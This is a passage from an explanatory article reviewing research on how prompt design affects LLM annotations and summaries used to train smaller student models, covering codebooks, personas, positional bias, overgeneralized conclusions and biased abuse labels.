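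| Qwen 3.5 397B | 70.5 → 66.2 | 50.1 → 83.0 | 43.6 → 74.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 64.1 → 63.3 | 53.1 → 70.8 | 38.8 → 64.4 |

The researchers attribute the difference to familiarity. Models' training text contains many examples of promises, but "level 2 reasoning" is a technical term from game theory that few texts define. Abuse is an everyday concept like promising, so a longer definition might not raise the news site's accuracy much on typical comments.

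Stating the site's rule in the prompt could still matter where the rule departs from everyday usage, but the annotator may not follow it there. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) cites work by Halterman and Keith on this problem: when a codebook's definition differs from what a model learned in training, the labels may measure the familiar concept instead of the researcher's. A site that permits insults against politicians, for example, should check the labels on comments about politicians separately.

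In Çelebi and Penczynski's detailed results, GPT-5.4 reached 82 to 88 percent agreement with human annotators when the prompt included the codebook's worked examples, and 74 to 81 percent without them. With examples, the four models together ranged from 68 to 88 percent, although the paper's summary gives 82 to 88 percent for all four. The examples made the largest difference on promises, where they raised GPT-5.4's agreement from 74 to 88 percent after the written definitions had added almost nothing. This suggests that examples can convey the boundary of even a familiar concept better than a definition.

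Expanding the codebooks by 50 to 275 percent with further relevant detail did not significantly change GPT-5.4's accuracy, and neither did adding the same amount of irrelevant text. A raw codebook with payment instructions and software notes worked about as well as a cleaned one. The added text did affect the smaller models when the prompt had no examples.

Decision rules may matter more than definitions. Nakamura and colleagues built prompts for 14 political science tasks from six parts, switched each part on or off, and ran all 64 resulting versions on seven open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. In one task, the definition of "climate security" is "climate change framed as an international security threat". The decision rules specify what counts as a yes or a no, and they classify threats to a country's existence as borderline if the text does not treat them as a security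 matter.

Including rules like these raised average agreement with the human coders by about 3.1 percentage points. Standardizing the label wording added 1.6 points, giving the model a role 1.3, including the definition 0.6, asking the model to reason step by step 0.6, and describing the original study 0.3. These averages cover both easy and hard texts. Because rules for borderline cases can help only with those cases, their gain there is probably larger.

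### Label names and formats

A label name is also a very short definition. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, changed one feature of a zero-shot prompt at a time and collected 100 answers per text from each of five open-weight models. The tasks were rating offensiveness and politeness, detecting irony, and classifying emotions. For each text, they compared the distribution of answers with the distribution under the original prompt, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

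Replacing the labels with synonyms, or with a finer or more extreme scale, shifted the answers most. Part of this is unavoidable, because a model can't choose "slightly offensive" if it isn't on the scale. But listing the same labels in a different order also caused large shifts. Typing errors or capital letters in the labels caused smaller ones. Definitions and requests for a justification had moderate effects, and emotional appeals such as "Respond fast!" had little effect. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, was the most stable.

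The layout of the instructions matters less, at least when they are detailed. Çelebi and Penczynski presented the same text in five formats, from headings with bulleted lists to unformatted text. They compared four of the formats with the fifth on each of the three tasks, which made 12 comparisons per model, and counted a difference as significant only if p was below 0.001. With the full codebook, GPT-5.4 had one significant loss, GPT-5.4 nano had one significant gain, and the Qwen models had none. With the minimal prompt, Qwen 9B had four gains and two losses, and GPT-5.4 had two gains and one loss. No format was reliably better, so a developer could not have predicted the gains.

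The instruction about the reply's format mainly determines whether the parser gets a label at all. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared two sets of ten prompts on small Llama models. One set used bare cues, such as a film review followed by "Sentiment:", and the other used a short instruction that named the task and the allowed labels. With the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, 14 percent of replies to the bare cues contained the correct label and no other, compared with 91 percent of replies to the instructions. The standard deviation across the ten wordings fell from 15 points to about one.

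Most of that gap arose because the model, given a bare cue, often continued writing about the film, not because it failed to recognize sentiment. When Pecher and colleagues ignored the written reply and compared the probabilities the model assigned to "positive" and "negative", the bare cues already gave 85 percent. A study that counts unusable replies as errors can therefore report that a model is very sensitive to prompt wording even when its decision boundary has hardly moved.

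### Explanations and scores

Developers ask for explanations so that they can check doubtful labels, but asking can change the labels. In Atreja and colleagues' experiment, asking for explanations raised the share of film reviews that GPT-3.5 labeled "neutral" from 20 to 54 percent, while human annotators had labeled 18 percent neutral. Very positive and very negative labels both became rarer. A student model trained on those labels would learn to label many clearly positive or negative reviews as neutral.

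The request for an explanation must have caused this shift, because the labels came before the explanations and could not draw on them. The researchers' parser discarded everything after the word "explanation", so it counted only labels that came first. The request may have made the model favor a label that would be easy to defend, but Atreja and colleagues could not establish the cause. The effect also depended on the model and the task. GPT-3.5's toxicity accuracy did not change, while Falcon's share of "toxic" labels rose from 78 to 92 percent. People had labeled 17 percent of the same comments toxic.

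Asking for explanations did improve Falcon's compliance. On the rumor task, the share of usable replies rose from 34 to 55 percent. This gain is no reason to ask for explanations when the annotator already answers in the right form.

Numerical scores let the developer set the decision boundary directly by choosing a cutoff afterward. Atreja and colleagues asked for a probability for every label, adding up to 1. On all four tasks, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were less accurate with scores than with labels. Some replies gave every label the same score, and others gave scores that added up to more than 1. Newer models presumably handle the arithmetic better, but scores that add up to 1 can still be poor estimates. The news site would have to check on its gold-labeled comments whether those scored 0.8 are abusive more often than those scored 0.6.

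### Personas and step-by-step reasoning

A persona such as "You are an experienced content moderator" doesn't tell the annotator how to label any comment, so any effect on the boundary between labels depends on what the model associates with the role. Çelebi and Penczynski tested a persona separately from a sentence that named the subject, such as "classify messages from a coordination game". With the full codebook, the persona alone had no significant effect on any of the four models.

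GPT-5.4 made three significant gains, of 2.8 to 3.6 percentage points, when the prompt included the sentence naming the subject, even with the whole codebook in the prompt. According to the paper's introduction, surface variation had no significant effect on this model, but that doesn't quite match the paper's results. Still, the name of a game is arguably information rather than surface variation, and the only other significant effect on GPT-5.4 with the full codebook was the single formatting loss.

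With the minimal prompt, these opening sentences had less predictable effects on the Qwen models. In nine comparisons per model, Qwen 397B had one significant gain and four losses, and Qwen 9B had four gains.

McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, found much larger swings. They ran six open-weight models, with 20 to 72 billion parameters, on four political science tasks and compared a standard prompt with two variants. One added the persona of an expert political scientist, and the other added a cue to think step by step. All three prompts contained examples, so these are few-shot results. Averaged over the models, both additions had an effect close to zero. For single combinations of model and task they could be drastic:

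- Llama 3.1 70B had to judge how near or distant the effects of climate change seem in European Parliament speeches. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.57 to 0.23 with the persona and rose to 0.64 with the step-by-step cue.
- DeepSeek R1 had to judge whether news articles described the American economy positively or negatively. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.47 with the step-by-step cue.

The Llama result rests partly on small samples, because the score is an average over the climate task's three steps and few sentences reach the last two. Of the 1,037 sentences, only about 112 mention environmental impacts and reach the second step, and about 45 reach the third. The models also ran at their default settings, which include some randomness. Chance alone probably doesn't explain a drop of 0.34, but repeating the test on more sentences would be useful.

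With zero-shot prompts, the best model was also different for each of the four tasks. A persona's success in a colleague's project with another model is therefore weak evidence that it will help the news site.

Reasoning models reason without being told to, and the developer can often set how much. Çelebi and Penczynski tested whether reasoning could replace a missing codebook. With the minimal prompt, high reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9.5 points on promises and 19.7 on coordination games but lowered it by 11.5 on the voting game. With the full codebook, high effort changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points on any task. Reasoning can't recover a definition that is in neither the prompt nor the model's training.

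When labeling promises, GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored about 83 percent with the minimal prompt but only about 73 percent with the full codebook. When it reasoned, the model may have applied the codebook's conditions more literally than the human annotators had. The smaller models were less affected. With the full codebook, reasoning raised their accuracy on promises by 6.5 to 9.4 points. A developer should therefore test a detailed prompt against a short one instead of assuming that the detailed one is better.

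### Human annotators and the same changes

If rewording the question also changes people's answers, the models' brittleness may partly reflect the task. Li and colleagues checked this for offensiveness and emotion by giving crowd workers either the original prompt or a variant as instructions. They had ten workers label each text under each version and compared the workers' answers with those of the five models.

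When people labelled offensiveness, their answers differed significantly from those under the original instruction if the researchers reversed the order of the labels, changed the scale or asked for a confidence score. When people labelled emotions, their answers changed if the labels contained typing errors or were replaced with synonyms, or if the instruction asked them to be careful. The request to be careful affected people much more than it affected the models.

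The average divergence from the original instruction was higher for people (0.33) than for the models (0.22), probably because ten human answers give a much rougher picture of a distribution than 100 model answers do. A better comparison is how much the divergence varied from one change to another, which had a standard deviation of 0.04 for people and 0.16 for the models. Li and colleagues conclude that people are less sensitive to changes in the instruction, especially typing errors and reversed labels.

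Their selection of variants exaggerates this difference. They could not test every variant on people, so they mainly chose the ones that had changed the models' answers most and least. The effects on the models were therefore bound to vary widely. A fair test would choose the variants without looking at the models' or the people's answers.

The study also found that people and models agreed better when both had the same instructions, particularly when the change was in how fine-grained the rating scale was. If the news site's human team creates gold labels using a long codebook and the chatbot works from a three-line summary, some of their disagreements will come from the instructions, and the team can't tell which ones.

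### Are vague prompts and small models to blame?

Çelebi and Penczynski suggest that prompt brittleness comes mostly from vague prompts and fairly small models. The best support comes from their own tests, where layout, personas and phrasing had almost no effect when the prompt included the full codebook. When they had the codebooks translated into Turkish or German and back, zero-shot accuracy changed by less than one point in all four models. Pecher and colleagues got unstable results from bare cues that didn't name the labels, and the largest model was the steadiest in Li and colleagues' tests.

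*The signal is the ceiling* reports a similar result from Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2025), who rated texts with 100 very different wordings of the instruction, from a 32-word telegram to 563 words of Shakespearean prose. The wording had minimal effect on how the ratings correlated. *Large Language Model Hacking* likewise attributes less than 1 percent of the explained variance in wrong research conclusions to the choice of prompt.

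Some evidence also counts against the claim. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that rearranging a prompt's clauses without changing its intended meaning shifted annotations by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to other phrasings. Replacing words with synonyms shifted them by only 3 points, which was not significant. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found substantial disagreement between prompts with the same meaning in both models it tested. These results contradict the claim only if the prompts were detailed and the models large. Llama 3.1 70B is a clearer counterexample because it is not a small model, and the persona disrupted its labeling even though the prompt contained both definitions and examples.

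Short instructions did not make the small models consistent across wordings either. With Pecher and colleagues' instruction prompts, Llama 3.2 3B's scores on film reviews still had a standard deviation of almost 20 points across ten wordings. On news topics, instructions sometimes lowered accuracy and widened the spread. Adding a few examples helped more reliably.

The claim also risks becoming circular. Çelebi and Penczynski propose that a prompt is well specified, meaning it contains enough information, if rewording it doesn't change the labels. But if every unstable prompt counts as underspecified, no result could show that a well-specified prompt is sensitive to rewording. Testing the claim requires a separate measure of how clear a codebook is, such as how closely trained people agree when they use it.

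Ambiguous texts are a third cause of unstable labels, besides vague prompts and small models. Nakamura and colleagues measured how often two prompts drawn at random from their 64 gave a text different labels. For the open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, in the studies where the human coders agreed best, this happened 4 percent of the time on texts where all three coders agreed and about 17 percent on texts that divided them. Six of the seven models showed this pattern, while Mistral 7B, the oldest, was unstable on both kinds of text. Some of the label changes may not be brittleness, because the 64 prompts differ in the information they give. The results still suggest that prompts matter most for comments that people find hard to label, such as "Only a fool would vote for this budget".

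Çelebi and Penczynski scored the models only on messages that both human annotators had labeled the same way. This left out the messages they disagreed on, and for promises their initial agreement was only moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48). The results may therefore understate how much surface variation changes labels in a full dataset. Their significance test can also miss changed labels, because it detects only a net change in accuracy. If a new format corrects 30 labels and spoils 30 others, the test detects no difference, although 60 labels have changed. A student model trained on the new labels could still learn a different boundary if the corrected and spoiled labels belong to different kinds of text.

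Labels can change even when the prompt does not. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) found that identical requests could return different labels even with the setting meant to remove randomness. Çelebi and Penczynski cite studies in which 8 to 12 percent of labels changed over 30 to 50 runs of the same prompt. A researcher who runs each wording only once can easily mistake this variation for an effect of the wording.

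The claim is therefore plausible for a large model with a detailed codebook and clear texts, but little more than a guess elsewhere. Çelebi and Penczynski's closed models all came from OpenAI, which has since released newer ones. Their texts were short messages from games with fixed rules and a narrow vocabulary. They note that tweets, speeches and interviews vary far more, and that many social science codebooks are closer to their minimal prompt. They did not test abuse, sarcasm or dialect, or codebooks with dozens of overlapping categories.

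The news site's prompt falls between their two extremes because it defines each label in one sentence but has no rule for borderline comments. The first improvement to try is adding such a rule, then a few examples if the developer is willing to give up a zero-shot prompt. Bullets, personas and polite phrasing are a lower priority, but varying them is a useful test. Comments whose labels change with the phrasing alone are good candidates for a human to read, and they may show which rule is missing.

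## Prompts for summaries and the summarizers trained on them

Suppose the news site also wants to train a small model to summarize its articles, using a chatbot's summaries as training data. A codebook specifies which comments count as abusive, but a request for a summary often leaves open what to keep, how much to write and who will read it. The small model then learns the chatbot's defaults for these choices.

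Summaries used as training data are also harder to check than labels. Under a clear codebook, most comments have one correct label, while an article has many acceptable summaries. Two good summaries may share few words, and leaving out a "not" can make a good summary wrong.

### How researchers measure a summary

A summary can do well on one aspect of quality and badly on another, so researchers measure several.

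| Aspect | Question | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Does the source support every claim? | A person or a model checks the summary against the source |
| Coverage | Does the summary contain the important points? | Share of an expert's list of points that it includes, or similarity to a human-written summary |
| Length | How long is it? | Word count |
| Style | Do the tone, tense and reading level suit the reader? | Readability formulas, or judges who pick the better of two summaries |

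Length is the only property of a summary that is easy to measure. ROUGE, the most common similarity score, counts the words and word sequences that two texts share, so it penalizes good paraphrases. BERTScore compares numerical representations of words, so it can match paraphrases. Both can give a high score to a summary that gets one crucial fact wrong.

Automatic checks of a summary's faithfulness are often wrong. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, collected eight datasets in which people had judged summaries of mostly long texts. At their best settings, a checker based on GPT-4o averaged 64.1 percent balanced accuracy and a smaller one called MiniCheck averaged 63.3 percent, while guessing would score 50. Changing the order of the source documents, which should make no difference, moved the GPT-4o checker's accuracy by up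 to 7.8 points. Newer checkers may do better, but a developer who filtered training summaries with either of these two would keep many unfaithful ones and discard many faithful ones.

Choosing the better of two summaries is no more reliable when they are close in quality. *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested this on news summaries. Agreement was barely above chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.064 among crowd workers and 0.044 among the researchers themselves. GPT-4 reversed its choice about half the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that LLM judges also tend to prefer machine-written summaries to human ones. A student trained on chatbot summaries could therefore score higher with such a judge just by sounding like a chatbot.

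### One text under three prompts

The text and summaries below are invented to illustrate what each prompt is likely to keep and drop.

> Researchers at two clinics asked 84 adults with mild insomnia to take a 20-minute walk every evening or keep to their usual routine. After 12 weeks, the walkers fell asleep 11 minutes sooner on average than the others. Total sleep time did not differ. Nineteen people dropped out, 14 of them walkers. The researchers said doctors should wait for a longer trial before recommending evening walks.

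| Prompt | Likely summary | Likely to drop |
|---|---|---|
| "Summarize this text." | A 12-week study of 84 adults with mild insomnia found that evening walks help people fall asleep 11 minutes sooner but do not increase total sleep. Longer trials are needed. | The dropouts |
| "Summarize this text in at most 15 words." | A short evening walk helps people with mild insomnia fall asleep faster, a study found. | The size of the effect, the unchanged sleep time, the dropouts and the researchers' caution |
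| "Summarize this text in two sentences for doctors deciding whether to recommend evening walks." | In a 12-week trial, 84 adults with mild insomnia walked in the evening or kept their routine, and the walkers fell asleep 11 minutes sooner but slept no longer. Fourteen of the 19 dropouts were walkers, and the researchers advised waiting for a longer trial. | The number of clinics and the length of the walk |

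An editor might accept any of the three. The length limit forces the annotator to choose what to include, and it usually keeps the main finding and drops the qualifications. If the prompt names a reader and a decision, the annotator has a reason to mention the dropouts, because they might mean that patients find the routine hard to follow. In the previous section's terms, the length limit and the purpose are both information, not surface variation.

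There is little direct evidence on how much this helps. Ghosh (2026), in *Less Back-and-Forth*, gave ChatGPT, Claude and Grok a research paper's abstract with either "Summarise this" or a prompt that added a role, a context and an answer format. The average score rose from 6.00 to 7.67 out of 8. But the test used only one abstract, and a quarter of the points were for following the prompt's stated requirements, when "Summarise this" contained almost none.

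Asking for brevity doesn't guarantee a consistent length. In *Not too long do read* (2025), very short summaries of scientific papers varied enormously in length and were sometimes harder to read than the papers' abstracts.

### Favoring one part of the source

Journalists put the main news first, so a summary that draws mostly on the opening of a news article may be a good summary. Favoring the opening is a fault only when important material comes later.

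The preference for the beginning of the source seems small on ordinary texts. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports average similarity scores of 0.83 to 0.86 between summaries and the beginning of the source, and 0.82 to 0.84 for the middle and the end. Only 4 to 8 percent of the summaries favored the beginning over the middle by at least 5 percent.

Long documents show a clearer pattern. In *ARC* (2025), zero-shot summaries of Canadian court cases drew mainly on the beginning and end of each case, while human-written summaries of the same cases did not. This comparison is more informative than a similarity score alone because it shows that the important arguments were not all in those two places.

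The content a summary takes from the middle of its input may also be less faithful. Wan and colleagues matched each summary sentence to the document that best supported it, so that leaving a document out did not count as an error. In four of six collections, most models were less faithful to the middle documents than to the first and last ones. Telling GPT-4o to focus on the middle documents helped on only some collections, and summarizing the documents separately before merging the summaries reduced faithfulness. MiniCheck produced these scores, so small differences mean little. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that errors also cluster toward the end of long summaries.

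When a summary combines several documents, their order can also affect the result. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, assembled 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one supporting abortion rights, one neutral and one opposed. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a neutral overview of each set in each of the six possible orders. The overviews scored 0.02 to 0.04 higher on BERTScore for similarity to whichever article came first. Position explained 4 to 7 percent of the variance in that score. It had no significant effect on ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on the longest shared word sequence, or on SummaC, an automatic measure of factual consistency.

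The BERTScore result suggests that the model gave the later articles somewhat less emphasis, not that it ignored them. The other two results are only weak evidence that order makes no difference. Ma notes that SummaC gives low scores to short overviews of long articles whatever their order. The statistical test also treated the six overviews of each set as unrelated, so differences between articles remained as noise and could hide a small effect.

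Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, found no effect of order. They had 13 open-weight models summarize groups of news articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and varied which kind came first. None of their 195 tests on five measures of fairness, such as political balance and neutral tone, was significant. Chance alone should have made about ten significant, so their reported p-values, all between 0.497 and 0.695, are probably averages that could hide individual effects. They also measured something different from Ma, since an overview can borrow more from the first article and still be politically balanced. Whether or not order matters, a developer can shuffle the documents so that no outlet always comes first in the training data.

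### Conclusions that become too broad

The invented 15-word summary turns "the walkers fell asleep 11 minutes sooner" into "a short evening walk helps people with mild insomnia". Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested how often chatbots generalize results this way. They had ten models summarize scientific abstracts and articles, and collected 4,900 summaries. The newest model dated from early 2025 and has since been replaced.

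A conclusion counted as generalized if it had at least one of three features: a claim about a whole category instead of a specified group, the present tense instead of the past, or a recommendation. The table gives the percentage of summaries that contained a generalized conclusion. The summaries were of 100 medical abstracts, only 20 of which contained one.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" request | Request for accuracy |
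|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies made most of them worse, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. Across all the abstracts and models, this instruction raised the odds of a generalized conclusion by a factor of 1.90 (95 percent confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26).

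Two of the paper's headline figures are easy to misread. When prompted for accuracy, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralized in 60 to 73 percent of cases. The paper's abstract gives 26 to 73 percent "even when explicitly prompted for accuracy", but that range covers all three prompts, and the 26 comes from DeepSeek with the plain request. The second figure, 4.85, is the ratio of the odds that LLM summaries of full articles contained broad generalizations to the odds for summaries by medical experts. The paper describes this as nearly five times more likely, but a ratio of odds can be much larger than a ratio of percentages. Llama 3.3's odds were 39 times those of the abstracts, while its percentage was about four and a half times theirs (89 against 20).

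The percentages also depend on what counts as a generalization. For the four older models, Peters and Chin-Yee break down the new generalizations by type, and in every test the total equals the number of summaries that changed from past to present tense, so tense seems to have determined the count. The percentages combine mild changes with ones that would matter to a patient. In a mild case, an abstract said that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with less cancer, and DeepSeek wrote "is associated". In a more serious one, an abstract reported that a procedure for blocked leg arteries "was safe and could be performed successfully" in certain patients, and DeepSeek called it "a safe and effective treatment option".

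The reason the accuracy request backfired is unknown. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, as telling people not to think of something can bring it to mind, but did not test this. DeepSeek also got much worse with the "step by step" request, which did not mention accuracy, so part of its decline with the accuracy request may come from changing the plain request at all. Peters and Chin-Yee tried only one wording for accuracy, and it didn't specify what a summary must preserve, such as the past tense, the group studied and the stated limits. They recommend enforcing the past tense but did not test it. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76 percent.

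The part of a paper that the annotator receives also matters. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), an LLM usually interpreted a paper's main result as stronger from the abstract than from the discussion section. The study tested only one model, but abstracts are the easiest part of a paper for developers to collect. *Generics in science communication* (2026) points out that a broad reading may sometimes be appropriate, since DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its readings with related findings or scientific consensus. But a summary that relies on outside knowledge is poor training data for a student model that should stick to the source.

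### What students gain and what they copy

Liu and colleagues trained BART, a model with about 350 million parameters, on LLM summaries of news articles. They then compared its summaries with GPT-3.5's on 50 articles, judging the pairs themselves. BART equaled or beat GPT-3.5 on 2 articles when trained on the dataset's original human-written summaries, and on 18 when trained on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summaries. The best version equaled or beat GPT-3.5 on 25. It was trained on Llama 2 summaries with contrastive training, which raises the probability of better candidate summaries relative to worse ones. These gains are large, but the dataset's human-written summaries were a weak baseline, since earlier studies had found that people preferred LLM summaries to them.

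Students trained in the ordinary way on summaries from four LLMs all came within 3 percent of their annotator's average length. The student trained with GPT-4's summaries wrote summaries about 16 percent longer than those of the student trained on human summaries. Because people and LLM judges both tend to rate longer summaries higher, some of the measured gain may be due to length. GPT-4 rated the best student above GPT-3.5, but the researchers slightly favored GPT-3.5. They did not score faithfulness separately, although they noticed no serious errors.

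A newer experiment did separate omissions from factual errors. In *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization*, Elaraby, Elhady and Litman (2026) trained four sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 on GPT-5-mini's summaries of 1,000 Canadian legal opinions. They checked the trained models' summaries against arguments that experts had marked as important.

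| Student size (parameters) | Arguments omitted, before → after training (%) | Arguments contradicted, before → after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 55.9 → 36.3 | 10.2 → 14.4 |
| 1.7 billion | 43.7 → 28.3 | 11.8 → 13.8 |
| 4 billion | 31.8 → 22.5 | 12.2 → 12.2 |
| 8 billion | 30.0 → 21.1 | 11.9 → 10.9 |

After training, all four students left out less, but the two smallest contradicted the source more often. For the smallest student, this seems to be because it mentioned more arguments, since it got roughly a fifth of the ones it mentioned wrong both before and after training.

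The largest student covered the arguments as well as GPT-5-mini did. Most of the improvement came from the first ten or so training summaries, which suggests that the students mainly learned what kind of content to select. Training on expert-written summaries of the same opinions worked worse for every student except the smallest. Elaraby and colleagues also used the open-weight Qwen3-14B as an annotator. Its summaries covered the arguments about as well as GPT-5-mini's, but the students trained on them did better at every size, perhaps because the writing was closer to what a Qwen student already produced.

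A student model picks up its annotator's summary length more easily than its faithfulness. Chaganti (2026), in *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter student on summaries that an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote of 401 news articles. Training closed 92 percent of the gap between the untrained student and the annotator on length, but 12 percent on faithfulness. On 22 test articles that consisted only of short excerpts, 55 percent of the student's summaries were faithful, compared with 74 percent for students of a Llama model of the annotator's size. The student may have learned to write three or four sentences even when the source had too little material to fill them. With so few excerpts and only LLM judges, this effect is not established, but it is worth following up.

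Training summaries can also teach a student to invent facts. *FactPEGASUS* (2022) describes this for XSum, an older dataset of one-sentence news summaries, about 70 percent of which contain something the article does not support. Models fine-tuned on XSum learned to add similar unsupported claims. Replacing such summaries with a chatbot's more faithful ones can therefore improve a student. In *Factual Dialogue Summarization via Learning from Large Language Models* (2024), the best student's summaries were at least as consistent with the source as human-written ones.

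Position effects can also persist through training. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) reports that models trained on synthetic documents and summaries still neglected evidence in the middle of the source. Shuffling the parts of the training documents could reduce this neglect, but the models then cited worse evidence.

Peters and Chin-Yee did not train a student model on their summaries, but one would probably copy the broad conclusions, because a consistent change from past to present tense is a simple pattern that appears in many examples. A developer can check for this change before training by counting the summaries that state a result in the present tense when the source uses the past.

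## Systematic errors that the annotator brings to its labels

Errors in labels are harder to see than a summary's change from past to present tense, which a developer can spot by comparing the summary with its source. The label ABUSIVE looks the same whether the annotator produced it because of an insult, the writer's dialect, or the position of the word ABUSIVE in the prompt.

### Changing one feature at a time

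Suppose the annotator flags 12 percent of the news site's comments in African American English and 6 percent of those in Standard American English. The difference could be due to bias, but the two groups of comments may also differ in topic, length and how much abuse they contain. Comparing averages can't separate these explanations.

A paired test can. The developer takes one comment, makes a copy that differs in a single feature, and sends both versions with the same prompt:

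- "Only a fool would vote for the Greens' budget."
- "Only a fool would vote for the Freedom Party's budget."

Over many such pairs, the effect of the feature is

effect = share flagged with the feature − share flagged without it.

The insult is the same in both versions, so it can't explain a difference. The developer should run each version several times, count the changed labels, and measure the average effect.

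A paired test compares an annotator's labels for a text before and after a feature is edited. A change in the label reveals an error only if the feature should not matter under the codebook and the edited text still reads like something a person would write. Even then, the test doesn't show which of the two labels is wrong.

### Label names and list positions

To choose a label, a language model gives each one a probability, and part of that probability comes from the label's own wording instead of the comment. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related preference that depends on the label's length. A label often consists of several tokens, and its probability is the product of theirs:

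P(label) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × ...

When software compares the probabilities of whole labels, a long label such as NOT_ABUSIVE tends to get a lower probability than a short one, because the probabilities of its tokens are multiplied together and none is larger than 1. Averaging over the tokens can overcorrect, because the last tokens of a long label are almost certain once the first ones are in place. Length matters less when a chatbot writes out its answer, because the first token largely settles the label.

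Calibration reduces such preferences by measuring them on a text without content and dividing them out:

adjusted score = P(label | comment) ÷ P(label | blank comment).

If the annotator gives ABUSIVE a probability of 0.55 for a comment but 0.70 for a blank one, the comment has made ABUSIVE less likely. Dividing each label's probability for the comment by its probability for the blank gives 0.55 ÷ 0.70 = 0.79 for ABUSIVE and 0.45 ÷ 0.30 = 1.5 for NOT_ABUSIVE, so the label changes to NOT_ABUSIVE. The 2025 study applies this idea to the probability of the full label, and its confidence scores were more reliable than those of earlier methods. The developer needs the model's probabilities for this, not just its written answers.

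The order in which the prompt lists the labels also affects the annotator's choice, as Li and colleagues found. One cause may be the training text, where rating scales usually run in a familiar direction. No order is neutral, but a developer can put ABUSIVE first in a random half of the requests so that the order doesn't push every doubtful comment toward the same label. The labels of those comments remain unreliable.

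### Rare classes

A prompt rarely tells the annotator how common each label is. In the news site's test, 20 percent of the comments were abusive. The annotator found 75 percent of them and wrongly flagged 12.5 percent of the harmless ones, so 60 percent of its flags were correct. If only 2 percent of all 50,000 comments are abusive and those two rates stay the same, the annotator

- finds 750 of the 1,000 abusive comments,
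- wrongly flags 6,125 of the 49,000 harmless ones,
- and is right in only 11 percent of its flags.

The annotator labels each comment as accurately as before, but most of the comments labelled ABUSIVE in the training set are now harmless. Developers often add abusive comments to a gold sample so that they have enough to count, and this hides the problem. Telling the annotator that abuse is rare might reduce the false alarms but would probably also make it miss more abuse.

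A model may stop using some categories when it has many to choose from. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, asked models to classify how a slur functions in a post, with eight options such as quotation, sarcasm and counter speech. When they added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, WildChat, a small older model, used only three of the eight categories, regardless of the post's content. Most of the other models became more accurate overall with the definitions.

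### Flagging too much or too little abuse

An annotator over-flags if it labels many harmless texts abusive, and under-flags if it labels many abusive texts harmless. A 2025 experiment by Zhang, Hangya and Fraser linked the direction of the error to the model's training. According to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), the instruction-tuned models Flan-T5 and OPT-IML under-flagged abuse, while Llama 2 Chat and GPT-3.5, which were also trained on human feedback, over-flagged it. These tendencies held across several datasets and prompts.

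Zhang and colleagues suggested a cause for each error. The instruction-tuned models had learned from datasets in which most texts were harmless, while training on human feedback had taught the others to err on the side of caution. Both explanations are plausible, but newer models have replaced all four models, and later results don't fit the contrast between the two groups well.

*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) used zero-shot prompts to test three open-weight models with 7 billion parameters on tweets that people had labeled.

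| Task | Model | Harmful tweets labeled harmless (%) | Harmless tweets labeled harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Zephyr | 31.6 | 23.9 |
| Hate speech | Mistral | 5.1 | 60.4 |
| Hate speech | Qwen 2.5 | 6.5 | 53.3 |
| Offensive language | Zephyr | 72.9 | 3.1 |
| Offensive language | Mistral | 31.2 | 16.5 |
| Offensive language | Qwen 2.5 | 26.3 | 18.1 |

Zephyr missed almost three quarters of the offensive tweets, although its developers had trained it heavily on preferences between answers, which according to the contrast should make it over-flag. Mistral and Qwen, which Kotte describes as over-applying harmful labels, did so only for hate speech. On offensive language, the share of harmful tweets they missed was larger than the share of harmless tweets they wrongly flagged. The three models differ in much besides their final training, so the experiment can't show what caused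 the errors. They are also older, small models.

The errors can also depend on the subject of the text. In *Guardians of Discourse* (2024), Flan-T5 wrongly flagged more texts about race, gender and sexual orientation than the other models did. This is compatible with the finding that it under-flags abuse in general, since an annotator can miss much of the abuse in a dataset and still flag harmless comments because they mention a particular group.

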